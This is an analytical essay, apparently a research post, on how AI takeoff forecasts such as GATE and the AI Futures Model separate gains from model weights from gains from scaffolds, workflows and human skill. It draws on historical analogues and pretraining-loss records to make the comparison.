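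GATE does include one kind of progress with frozen weights. The number of "digital workers" on a task is the effective compute devoted to it divided by the compute one worker needs. If the planner stopped all training while software efficiency kept improving, the same chips would support more digital workers, but only on tasks AI could already do. Real scaffolds can both save compute and extend the range of tasks. For example, a web browser or a command line lets a model attempt work it previously couldn't.

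GATE barely models human skill. By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the remaining tasks and are fully productive there. The alternative setting never lets them move, and no intermediate setting represents retraining. Installing chips or machinery quickly costs extra, but reorganising a company has no comparable cost. The planner deploys AI on a task once the benefits exceed the computing costs.

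The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper, could not tell how it accounted for AIs becoming more effective at research. He also complained, in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, that it did not distinguish compute for research experiments from compute for training and running models. Both criticisms bear on the ecosystem because better tools and more practised researchers would plausibly get more out of each dollar and each experiment, but in GATE's equation software research responds only to how much is spent on it.

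### The AI Futures Model

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027, helped build a narrower model of what happens inside a leading AI company. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) has three stages: AI takes over coding, then it takes over the rest of AI research, and finally it improves itself until it far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The model's inputs are human researchers, computing power for experiments, computing power for training, and the AIs' own labour.

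Coding ability determines how fast the company can carry out experiments. "Research taste", meaning skill in choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much each one is worth. In outline, the loop is

experiments × research taste → software efficiency,

software efficiency × training compute = effective compute,

effective compute → better coding and better taste.

Each further gain in software efficiency requires more research than the last. Takeoff accelerates if AI's research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh this, and otherwise fades until the company gets more compute. Faster coding matters less over time because the company runs short of compute for its experiments.

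The first main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The December 2025 version estimated the effective compute this requires by extrapolating METR's time horizons to a length guessed to be sufficient. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo reduced his guess, for tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time, from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He and Lifland also shortened their median estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

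In this model, estimates of software efficiency can include scaffold progress. The mid-2026 version measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and attributes any increase at constant training compute to software research. Some of the underlying benchmark scores depend on tools and on how long the AI thinks, so year-to-year improvements in either count as better training algorithms. METR's horizons carry the same risk, although METR's fairly simple scaffolds probably keep it small.

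| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds | Inside fixed automation thresholds | Inside fixed automation thresholds | Inside software efficiency, through the benchmarks |
| Longer thinking | Separate trade-off with training | Separate multiplier with a ceiling | Inside software efficiency, through the benchmarks |
| Workflow and skill | Up to a year of change, inside the thresholds | Nowhere | Inside the uplift and revenue figures used since mid-2026 |
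| Delay before adoption | Nowhere; the author adjusted for it by hand | Nowhere | Only as far as current uplift or revenue reflects it |

### Waiting for a training run

A new training algorithm does not improve an AI that has already been trained. Until mid-2026, however, better algorithms in the AI Futures Model immediately made the AIs doing the research more capable, which sped up the next improvement. The forecasters then began to simulate the leading company's training run, so that new algorithms help only once the company has used them to train an AI. This change made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

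Training time delays the fastest takeoff scenarios most. As a simplified example, suppose that AI improves in ten steps, that the first takes four months, and that each later step takes two thirds as long as the one before. All ten steps take just under 12 months, and the last takes about three days. Now suppose that every step requires its own two-month training run, and that the company does one run at a time while its researchers prepare the next. The first two steps are unaffected, but each of the remaining eight now takes two months, so the total rises to almost 23 months. Training runs of this length would not delay a takeoff whose steps all took longer than two months.

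A company could ease the limit by combining several discoveries in one run or by making its runs shorter. Davidson had already said that repeating months-long training runs might be a bottleneck after AI reached human level, but he still expected superintelligence within a year of that point. One AI Futures forecaster allowed for further steps that nobody had thought of by giving a 25% chance that something would make takeoff last at least six months.

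While a new model is in training, the company's agents can improve the current model's scaffold by rewriting its tools, instructions and memory systems. These changes take effect as soon as colleagues install them. If scaffold work raised the speed of research by 10% a month, part of the feedback loop would continue between models, and research would be 21% faster by the end of a two-month training run.

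As long as the AI Futures Model counts scaffold gains as software efficiency, it makes them wait for training, even though a scaffold can be changed without a training run. The new constraint therefore probably slows takeoff too much. It is hard to say by how much, partly because scaffolds are limited by what the weights make possible, and a company short of experiment compute gains little from faster coding. Some changes to the weights also arrive quickly, such as Cursor's updates every five hours. The delay matters most for discoveries that need a large new training run, so a better takeoff model would apply different delays to large runs, small updates and scaffold changes.

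### Uplift and revenue as yardsticks

The mid-2026 version added two alternatives to time horizons for estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs: coding uplift among software engineers at the leading companies, and the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and they give uplift the most weight because it has a more natural connection to the milestone. Nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs to replace a coding staff, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

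Uplift combines the effects of weights, scaffold, workflow and skill, so it is a poor measure of the weights alone. The forecasters' evidence, such as a survey of Anthropic's staff and METR's trials with developers, all measures this combined effect. The model then uses current uplift and its growth rate to calculate the level of effective compute that would produce the uplift of an Automated Coder. It therefore attributes all growth in uplift to effective compute, whatever the source.

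The raw survey answers implied that uplift minus one was doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about three and a half months because they judged that Claude Mythos Preview, the newest model in the period, had arrived ahead of the long-term capability trend. This correction assumes that better weights caused the whole rise. If engineers also spent those months learning to use agents and rebuilding their tools, part of the rise had nothing to do with how early the model came out.

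Revenue has the same problem to a greater degree. The forecasters found that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and the share of computing power that goes to customers. Sales staff, product design and the pace at which customers adopt existing products affect it too. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users with technology that was already available, and measuring capability by revenue would have shown this as a large increase in capability. Claude Code passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue within about nine months of its release because of a combination of new models, a new product and new habits.

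Suppose that half of the past growth in revenue, on a logarithmic scale, came from such sources. Fifteen points of capability would then multiply revenue by about 3.2, the square root of ten, rather than by ten. If the milestone corresponded to revenue 100 times today's, it would be 30 points away under the original relation and 60 under the corrected one, assuming capability alone had to produce the increase. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, the correction would lengthen the forecast from two years to four.

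One way to test whether a measure isolates model progress is to ask whether it would keep rising if training stopped tomorrow. Revenue surely would as more customers signed up, and uplift probably would as engineers gained experience and tools improved. Time horizons measured in a fixed scaffold would stay the same. By this test, time horizons are the best of the three at isolating the contribution of the model weights, although the forecasters emphasize uplift more.

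Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But the uplift and revenue methods share a cause, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. If a burst of adoption and learning raised both uplift and revenue in 2025 and 2026, it would have brought both forecasts forward. The agreement with time horizons is more informative, although he also had to guess the required horizon.

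### The uplift calculation

The forecasters also published a version simple enough to work by hand. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of one means that AI makes no difference. If current uplift is *U*₀, the target is *U** and uplift minus one doubles every *d* months, the time to the target is

*d* × log₂[(*U** − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1)].

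Kokotajlo's median estimates in mid-2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a target uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, putting the milestone in spring 2028.

Suppose that half of the growth rate came from the ecosystem, because engineers were catching up with what the models could already do, and that this catch-up is over. If the model and ecosystem contributions multiply, removing half of the rate doubles the doubling time to 10 months. The same 4.25 doublings then take 42 months, which moves the milestone to around the end of 2029. If the catch-up lasts another year, they take 30 months.

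| Assumption about growth in uplift | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|
| Continues at the present rate | 21 |
| Ecosystem supplied a quarter and stops now | 28 |
| Ecosystem supplied half and stops in a year | 30 |
| Ecosystem supplied half and stops now | 42 |
| Ecosystem supplied three quarters and stops now | 85 |

The division affects the forecast about as much as current uplift, the most disputed number in the calculation. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04, which would mean AI has barely helped so far, as roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2, with his other estimates unchanged, puts the target 44 months away. Finding that half of the growth was a temporary catch-up would delay the forecast almost as much as lowering current uplift to 1.04. By comparison, raising the target from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months.

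A good objection to the 42-month case is that the ecosystem may never finish catching up, because each new model brings abilities that people haven't yet learned to use. The ecosystem's contribution would fade only if tools and habits adapted faster than models improved. This could happen if, for instance, most engineers had already switched from writing code to supervising agents, a change they can make only once. As long as training continues, the true figure could easily be near 21 months, even if the ecosystem's share of progress is large.

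That objection leads to the opposite error when training stops. Suppose, with the same even split, that a pause freezes the weights when uplift is 2. A model in which uplift depends only on effective compute predicts that uplift stays near 2, apart from any gain from running more copies. But if there is plenty of unused capability, the ecosystem's half of the growth rate continues, and uplift minus one doubles every ten months. Uplift then reaches about 3.3 after one year and 6.3 after two. If the unused capability never ran out, uplift would reach 20 after the same 42 months as before, without any new weights.

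Growth at this rate would eventually use up the frozen model's unused capability. If the model could support an uplift of at most 6 in an ideal ecosystem, this would happen after about 23 months, and growth would stop well short of an Automated Coder. Usefulness would still have grown rapidly for almost two years after the pause began. Forecasting this growth requires knowing how much capability is unused at the start of the pause, which the past growth rate of uplift does not reveal. Two companies could have the same history of uplift even if one is close to the limit of its current model and the other is far below it.

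### A forecast with the scaffold held fixed

Few forecasters have published separate predictions for simple and elaborate scaffolds, which would let readers check how they divided the growth. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) gives such predictions for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported problems in Python projects. The paper calls the two conditions low and high elicitation, where elicitation means the effort put into getting the best performance out of a model.

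For low elicitation, they ran 17 models in one scaffold of their own. It provided a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and it stopped after 50 messages or two million tokens. It made only one attempt at each task and had no benchmark-specific instructions. For high elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards, where developers had used different scaffolds for different models. At the start, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

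To make the forecast, Pimpale and colleagues first fitted a straight line to the leading models' ratings over time on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating a model's rating to its score on the benchmark. Of the six such methods they had tested on past results from 38 models, this one came second, with a typical error of about 9.5 percentage points on leading models. They preferred it to the method that came first because nearly every leading model had a rating.

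The study comes close to separating the effect of better models from the effect of better scaffolds. Its low-elicitation curve shows how new models perform in a fixed scaffold. Its high-elicitation curve mixes the two effects, because the scaffolds on the leaderboards changed from model to model.

For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. The high-elicitation forecast was slightly too optimistic, since the best published scores at that point were a little over 80%. The low-elicitation forecast was much too low. In September 2025, Anthropic had already reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scaffold with only two tools, a command line and a file editor. The expected 33-point gap had nearly closed, mainly because scores with low elicitation were higher than forecast.

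The comparison isn't exact. Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason at length before acting, which the low-elicitation condition excluded, and its runs may have exceeded the 50-message limit. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored recent advances in the use of extra thinking time. Still, elaborate scaffolds supplied much of the planning, checking and retrying in 2024, and by late 2025 developers were training models to do these things themselves. Anyone who treated the original gap as a lasting contribution from scaffolds would have credited the ecosystem with gains that new models later achieved without those scaffolds.

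The same may not happen on other tasks. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that the choice of scaffold still changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by as much as 28 points on GAIA, a benchmark of research and browsing tasks for general assistants.

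## What the history of software and machinery shows

Language models are too new for anyone to have a long record of how old models perform in new scaffolds, or new models in old ones. Researchers have made similar comparisons for older technologies, and in one field they covered all four combinations of old and new needed to separate the two sources of progress cleanly.

### Old solvers on new computers

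A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for a combination of true and false values that makes it true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three dating from 2016 to 2019 on two computers, a Pentium III from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas.

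| Formulas solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| At least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| At least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

In an analogy with AI, the computer corresponds to the model and the solver to the scaffold. The computer is a general-purpose machine that people other than the solver's developers improve, and the solver determines what the machine works on.

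On average, the new computer alone added 27 formulas and the new solvers alone added 41, but the two together added 138. The other 70, about half of the gain, came from the interaction between them. The solvers' share of the gain is therefore 30% if they are counted first and 80% if they are counted last. The number of formulas that at least one solver could handle rose by 37 with either change alone, and the interaction added another 37.

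*Algorithmic progress in language models* cites this experiment as a sign that better algorithms have mattered as much as better hardware. The comparison is fair for each change alone, but it leaves out the interaction between them, which was at least as large as either effect.

The benefit of a new computer depended heavily on the solver. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 formulas on the old machine and 76 on the new one. MapleSat19, which won a major competition in 2019, went from 77 to 195. It was the best solver on the new machine but the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. Training a model inside its own scaffold could similarly make its performance depend on that scaffold.

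Even these four cells do not fully separate old technology from new, because Fichte and colleagues compiled the old solvers with modern compilers and ran modern operating systems on both computers. They left out BerkMin, a well-known old solver, because it would not run on any recent version of Linux. They also chose formulas that were not too hard for the old solvers or too easy for the new ones. New solvers on the new computer still came close to the maximum of 200, which may hide some of the interaction.

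Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) did similar work in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* for linear and mixed-integer programming. Linear programming finds the best plan within limits such as budgets and capacities. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must also be whole numbers. They found that the same old solver ran about 20 times faster on a new computer than on an old one. They then compared old and new solvers on the new computer, using the fastest solver from each period for every problem. The new solvers were about 9 times faster at linear programming and 50 times faster at mixed-integer programming. Multiplying by the hardware gain gives total speedups of about 180 and 1,000 times. On a logarithmic scale, better solvers account for 42% of the first total and 57% of the second.

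There are no results for new solvers on old computers, because the new programs would not run on them. The calculation therefore measures the gain from hardware first, using the old solvers, and then the gain from new solvers on new computers. This counts any interaction between the two as solver progress. The interaction was probably substantial, since the new solvers could use eight processor cores and much more memory, which do little or nothing for the old programs.

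The factor of 50 leaves out what Koch and colleagues regard as the most impressive progress, because it covers only problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. In a standard collection of 240 problems, there were 149 that no old solver could finish in a day, even on the new computer. The new solvers typically needed less than two minutes for them. The average speed-up on the collection ranges from 37 to 8,125 depending on how an analyst scores the failures, so Koch and colleagues refused to combine the results for the two groups of problems. Compute-equivalent gains have the same weakness when the older system cannot do a task at all.

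A faster computer could not have made up for the missing methods. Raising the time limit from 2 hours to 24 let the old solvers solve only 14 more problems. The analogy with AI is weakest here, because a faster processor only carries out the same steps sooner, whereas a new model can produce steps that its scaffold doesn't supply, as newer models did on SWE-bench Verified. The history of solvers therefore probably overstates how long a scaffold's contribution lasts.

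Koch and colleagues also think that hardware and algorithms fit together less well than they used to. Chip makers mainly add cores, which let a solver explore more branches of its search at once, while solver developers mainly look for ways to explore fewer branches. Some hardware is available for years before suitable software exists. Graphics processors had been widely available for about a decade by 2020, yet none of the leading solvers used them. Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* lists a benchmark for graphics processors among the developments of 2026.

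### Tools, experience and ability in software projects

Using a solver takes little skill, but most software work depends on people. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of programming into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulties are deciding exactly what a program should do and how its many parts fit together, while the accidental ones come from the tools, such as an awkward programming language or a slow computer. Brooks predicted that no single advance in technology or management would raise productivity tenfold within a decade.

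Part of Brooks's argument is arithmetic. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of a team's time, a tool that eliminates all of it multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least 90%, and Brooks thought the share was already lower than that because inventions such as high-level languages had removed so much accidental work.

With a small change, the same arithmetic describes what an ecosystem can add to frozen weights. Let *m* be the share of a job that the model could do in an ideal ecosystem, and *e* the fraction of that share that people actually hand over to it. If the AI's own working time is negligible, then

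uplift = 1 / (1 − *m* × *e*).

Suppose a model can do 80% of a job and people hand over half of that, so productivity uplift is 1.67x. A new model that can do 90% would raise uplift to only 1.82x if people still handed over half of what it can do. A perfect ecosystem, in which people hand over everything the model can do, would raise uplift to 5x with the old model and 10x with the new one. The new model therefore adds 9% to productivity in the poor ecosystem and doubles it in the perfect one.

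Brooks assumed that people would keep doing the essential work. Models now also do some of the design and specification, so further training can raise *m* past any limit set by the accidental share. If the weights are frozen, *m* stays fixed and progress ends when *e* reaches one.

For separate figures on tools, experience and ability, the best-known source is COCOMO II, a formula for estimating the cost of software projects. The USC Center for Software Engineering (2000) calibrated it on data from past projects. It has the form

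effort = *A* × size^*E* × *EM*₁ × *EM*₂ × … × *EM*₁₇,

where *A* is a constant, *E* reflects how effort grows with the size of the program, and each effort multiplier *EM* equals 1 for an ordinary project. Dividing the multiplier for the worst rating by the one for the best rating gives the range of each factor.

| Factor | Worst rating | Best rating | Multipliers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of analysts | 15th percentile | 90th percentile | 1.42 and 0.71 | 2.00 |
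| Ability of programmers | 15th percentile | 90th percentile | 1.34 and 0.76 | 1.76 |
| Experience with the type of application | 2 months or less | 6 years | 1.22 and 0.81 | 1.51 |
| Software tools | Basic editing and debugging | Mature tools integrated with the whole process | 1.17 and 0.78 | 1.50 |
| Experience with the language and tools | 2 months or less | 6 years | 1.20 and 0.84 | 1.43 |
| Experience with the platform | 2 months or less | 6 years | 1.19 and 0.85 | 1.40 |

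If staff ability stands for the model, and tools and experience stand for the ecosystem, the two sides are nearly equal. The two ability ratios multiply to about 3.5. The three experience ratios multiply to 3.0, and including tools raises that to 4.5. Most of the ecosystem's side is therefore experience, which takes years to build up.

These ratios compare projects at one time, and the manual contains only one clue about growth. Tools that counted as ordinary in the 1981 version of COCOMO count as very poor in the 2000 version. By the newer multipliers, moving from the old standard to the new one cuts effort by only about 15%. That is a small gain from about two decades of better tools, although it leaves out any larger or more complex programs that the new tools made possible. Because the formula multiplies its factors, it assumes that weak and strong teams gain from good tools in the same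 proportion, so it cannot show an interaction like the one Fichte and colleagues found.

Another multiplier covers "platform volatility", how often the hardware and software underneath a program change. It is 0.87 when a major change comes once a year and 1.15 when one comes every two months. If an AI model counts as part of the platform, frequent new models increase the effort a project needs. Suppose each new model also resets the team's platform experience from a year (a multiplier of 1.00) to two months (1.19). A project that gets a new model every two months then needs about 57% more effort than one that gets a new model every year. This is probably too pessimistic for AI, because a new model accepts instructions in the same language as the old one. Much of a user's experience therefore carries over, and the new model's greater ability may make up for the rest.

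### Steelworks, motors and hidden investment

Economists distinguish embodied technical change, which arrives in new equipment, from disembodied change, which gets more out of equipment already installed. How this applies to AI depends on what counts as the equipment. If model weights do, new weights are embodied change and a better scaffold for an existing model is disembodied. A better training algorithm is disembodied with respect to chips, because existing chips can run it, but embodied with respect to weights, because it helps users only through new weights. GATE in effect counts chips as the equipment, while the AI Futures Model now counts weights.

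The classic example of disembodied change is a steelworks at Horndal in central Sweden. According to an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, for 15 years from the mid-1930s the plant's owners invested only in minor repairs and replacing broken equipment. Output per worker still rose by about 2% a year, or roughly 35% in total. The Swedish economist Erik Lundberg named this the Horndal effect, and other economists have attributed it to learning by doing.

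Horndal makes it plausible that a frozen model would become more useful for years as people learned to work with it, but it is a poor guide to the rate. At 2% a year, output per worker takes 35 years to double, which is far too slow to matter in a takeoff. Steelworkers also had to learn on the spot, while a programmer can copy somebody else's scaffold in minutes. And the plant became famous because its record was surprising, while neglected plants that stagnated drew less attention.

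Factory owners took decades to reorganise their factories around electric power. *The dynamo and the computer* (David, 1990) uses this history to explain why heavy spending on computers had done so little for productivity. Steam-powered factories drove their machines through long rotating shafts and belts. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how factory owners often just added electric motors to this arrangement, with each motor turning a section of shaft for a group of machines.

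Later factories gave each machine its own motor, so they no longer needed the heavy shafts. Buildings could be lighter and single-storey, machines could stand in the order materials passed through them, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considered the greater output from the same labour and capital more important than the energy savings.

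In United States manufacturing, output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. Over the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%.

Other changes coincided with the surge, so it can't be read only as the delayed effect of better factories around an unchanged motor. Electricity became much cheaper after 1914. Mass immigration from Europe ended, real industrial wages rose by 50% to 70%, and employers began to hire more carefully and keep their workers longer. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of these developments, and no experiment can now separate their effects.

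Some factories benefited from electrification before the 1920s. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926, found that electrification raised both output and productivity. The long delay before gains appeared in national statistics may therefore reflect slow adoption as well as slow reorganisation. Many owners had good reason to wait, since replacing a working plant was unprofitable.

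A company that adds an AI assistant to an unchanged workflow resembles a factory with one motor per group of machines. The comparison supports the view that existing models have a good deal of unused capability, but the delay in using it may not be as long as it was for factories. Walls and shafts last for decades, whereas a company can replace most of its software much sooner. Job descriptions, approval procedures and customers' habits are slower to change, as the old factory buildings were.

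Reorganisation also distorts the statistics while it is under way. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that companies adopting a major technology spend labour and money on training, new procedures and redesigned products. Accountants record the cost but mostly not the asset, so productivity appears to fall or stagnate. Later the hidden assets contribute to output, and productivity appears to rise faster than it really does. For one type of capital, the amount by which statistics understate productivity growth is

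(*λ*/*z* − 1) × (*zI*/*Y*) × (*g_I* − *g_K*).

Here *λ*/*z* is the total value, recorded and unrecorded, created per dollar of recorded investment, *zI*/*Y* is recorded investment as a share of output, and *g_I* and *g_K* are the growth rates of investment and the capital stock. Suppose each recorded dollar comes with two unrecorded ones, and recorded investment is 2% of output. If investment grows by 40% a year and the capital stock by 20%, the statistics understate productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the capital stock still grows by 15%, the statistics overstate productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points.

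In the version of the paper published in 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden assets connected with computer hardware and software raises the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. AI was then a minor part of the economy. Companies had invested $26 billion to $39 billion in it in 2016, and each of those dollars would have had to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment to explain the recent slowdown in growth. A revised version of the paper called AI's effect on measured productivity ["small but growing"](#).

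The same distortion can affect measurements of uplift. If one engineer in ten spends a quarter building scaffolds, the team's recorded output falls by about a tenth, and the benefit appears in later quarters. If a new model arrives in the meantime, the gain is likely to be attributed to it. In the economic model used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, companies invest and harvest in separate periods because the hidden assets last. If a workflow loses most of its value within months, companies invest and harvest at nearly the same time, and both the early dip and the later overshoot shrink.

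### Short-lived models and self-built tools

Factory owners could plan around an electric motor that would work much the same way for decades. AI companies now replace their leading models within months, often before users have finished adapting to them. Suppose a business rebuilds a workflow around a model at a cost equal to six months of the workflow's initial benefits, and a new model arrives every four months. If the first new model makes the workflow useless, the business gets only four months of benefits and loses money. If each new model instead halves the workflow's monthly benefit, the business eventually gets the equivalent of 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 months of initial benefits, which is more than the rebuilding cost.

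Fast replacement therefore favours investments that work with any model, such as good tests, clean data and clear documentation. It discourages investments tailored to one model, so some of each model's capability goes unused. If training paused, a workflow built around the last model would keep its value for as long as that model stayed in use, and companies could justify projects that are not worthwhile today. The ecosystem might then improve faster than it did before the pause, at least for a while, and a forecaster who extended its past growth rate would underestimate its progress.

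AI can also build part of its own ecosystem, which no motor or processor could do. *FormuEvo* (2026) does this in the field that Koch and colleagues studied. It uses a language model to guide an evolutionary search for formulations of mixed-integer problems that solvers can handle efficiently. Other researchers let agents search for better scaffolds. If agents cut the cost of rebuilding the workflow from six months of benefits to two, rebuilding is worthwhile even if the new workflow lasts for only one four-month generation. The historical delays are therefore the least reliable guide for tools that consist entirely of software. They remain more relevant where people have to retrain, renegotiate responsibilities or learn to trust the results.

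Tools built by models also make it harder to separate model progress from ecosystem progress. If a new model writes a better scaffold and an old model then scores higher in it, the gain counts as an ecosystem effect. But that scaffold might not exist without the training run that produced the new model. During a pause, the last model could still build tools, but what it could build would depend on abilities that were no longer improving.

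## Measurements of the weights alone

Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text that was not in its training data. Companies produce a base model by training it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The loss measures the model before reinforcement learning and other further training, and before it has a scaffold, a task or a user.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The base model receives "I really like", and the evaluator looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The evaluator does this for every token in the test text and averages the negative logarithms:

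loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where *n* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

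When loss is measured, the base model uses no tools, keeps no notes and gets no second attempt. If the test text and tokenization stay the same, a lower loss can only come from different weights. But loss measures only the result of pretraining, which is just part of what the weights contribute. In Raschka's summary, pretraining gives a model knowledge, further training lets the model access that knowledge, and the scaffold lets the model apply it.

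### OpenAI's loss record

AI companies rarely publish their models' loss, partly because it shows competitors how they compare. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist gave the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from its own codebase (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training models to predict text better and better, and that developers should therefore track loss and base shared safety standards on it.

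The loss hardly changed for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though the larger GPT-4.5, which came between them, was an exception. The loss began falling again with GPT-5.3 and was far lower by GPT-6.2.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the losses of the released models, leaving out an internal model that OpenAI had also plotted. The bend fell in February 2026. Loss declined by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The annual decline in perplexity rose from 2% to 14%.

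The record covers only 13 models, so the ratio depends on which fit is used. METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. In their simplest form, they relate loss *L* to effective compute *C* by

*L* = *L*_∞ + *a* × *C*^(−α),

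where *L*_∞ is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text, and *a* and α are constants. If the logarithm of effective compute grows at a steady rate *g*, the loss falls each year by about

α × *g* × (*L* − *L*_∞).

The last term shrinks as the loss approaches the floor, so steady growth in effective compute brings smaller and smaller improvements. For loss to fall seven times faster, *g* would have to rise more than sevenfold. A company whose effective compute had been growing tenfold a year would need growth of more than ten-millionfold a year, which is absurd. But if its effective compute for pretraining had been growing by only 50% a year, it would need growth of about 18-fold, which is conceivable for a company with spare hardware and a backlog of unused research.

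The arithmetic therefore suggests that OpenAI's pretraining was unusually slow before 2026. The LessWrong user gw suspected the same for other reasons. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw's default hypothesis is that the company solved its problems, applied the research it had saved up and then scaled up quickly with computing power it already had, though gw does not claim to have proved this.

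Anthropic's results fit that explanation fairly well. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, possibly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The two companies used different test texts, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

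A forecast depends heavily on whether OpenAI was catching up. If it was, the backlog would eventually run out and loss would return to a slower decline. Extending the new line is more reasonable if the faster pace comes from a lasting change in how the company does research.

Part of the bend could also be an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that the test text was small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. If the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.50 per token, the total loss is 500. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens and the model predicts the whole file equally well, the loss per token rises to 0.56. That apparent setback would cancel two and a half years of progress at the old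 rate. An uncorrected change like this would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was and exaggerate the later acceleration.

### Whether tooling explains the recent gains

OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026 on a test that involves no tooling. Unless the whole bend in OpenAI's record is an artefact, people who credit recent gains mostly to tooling can't argue that base models had stopped improving that year and that better products hid this.

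The loss misses a large part of what changed in the weights during the flat years before 2026, so those years support the argument less than they seem to. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Epoch AI found that leading reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, so this 22-point gap is more than a year and a half of progress. Much of it came from reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. Some came from letting o3 think for longer, which counts as an ecosystem gain, and the loss can't separate the two. Kaplan likewise reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability scores while hardly changing the loss.

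Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined this period with four other measures. Progress on three of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, sped up when reasoning models arrived, and was two to three times faster among reasoning models than among other models. The fourth, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models in that test get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools.

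The lack of acceleration in tests without tools could mean that tools caused it elsewhere. Epoch AI gives another possible explanation, that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The result is a reason to run more tests without tools, but it can't establish how much of the acceleration came from tools.

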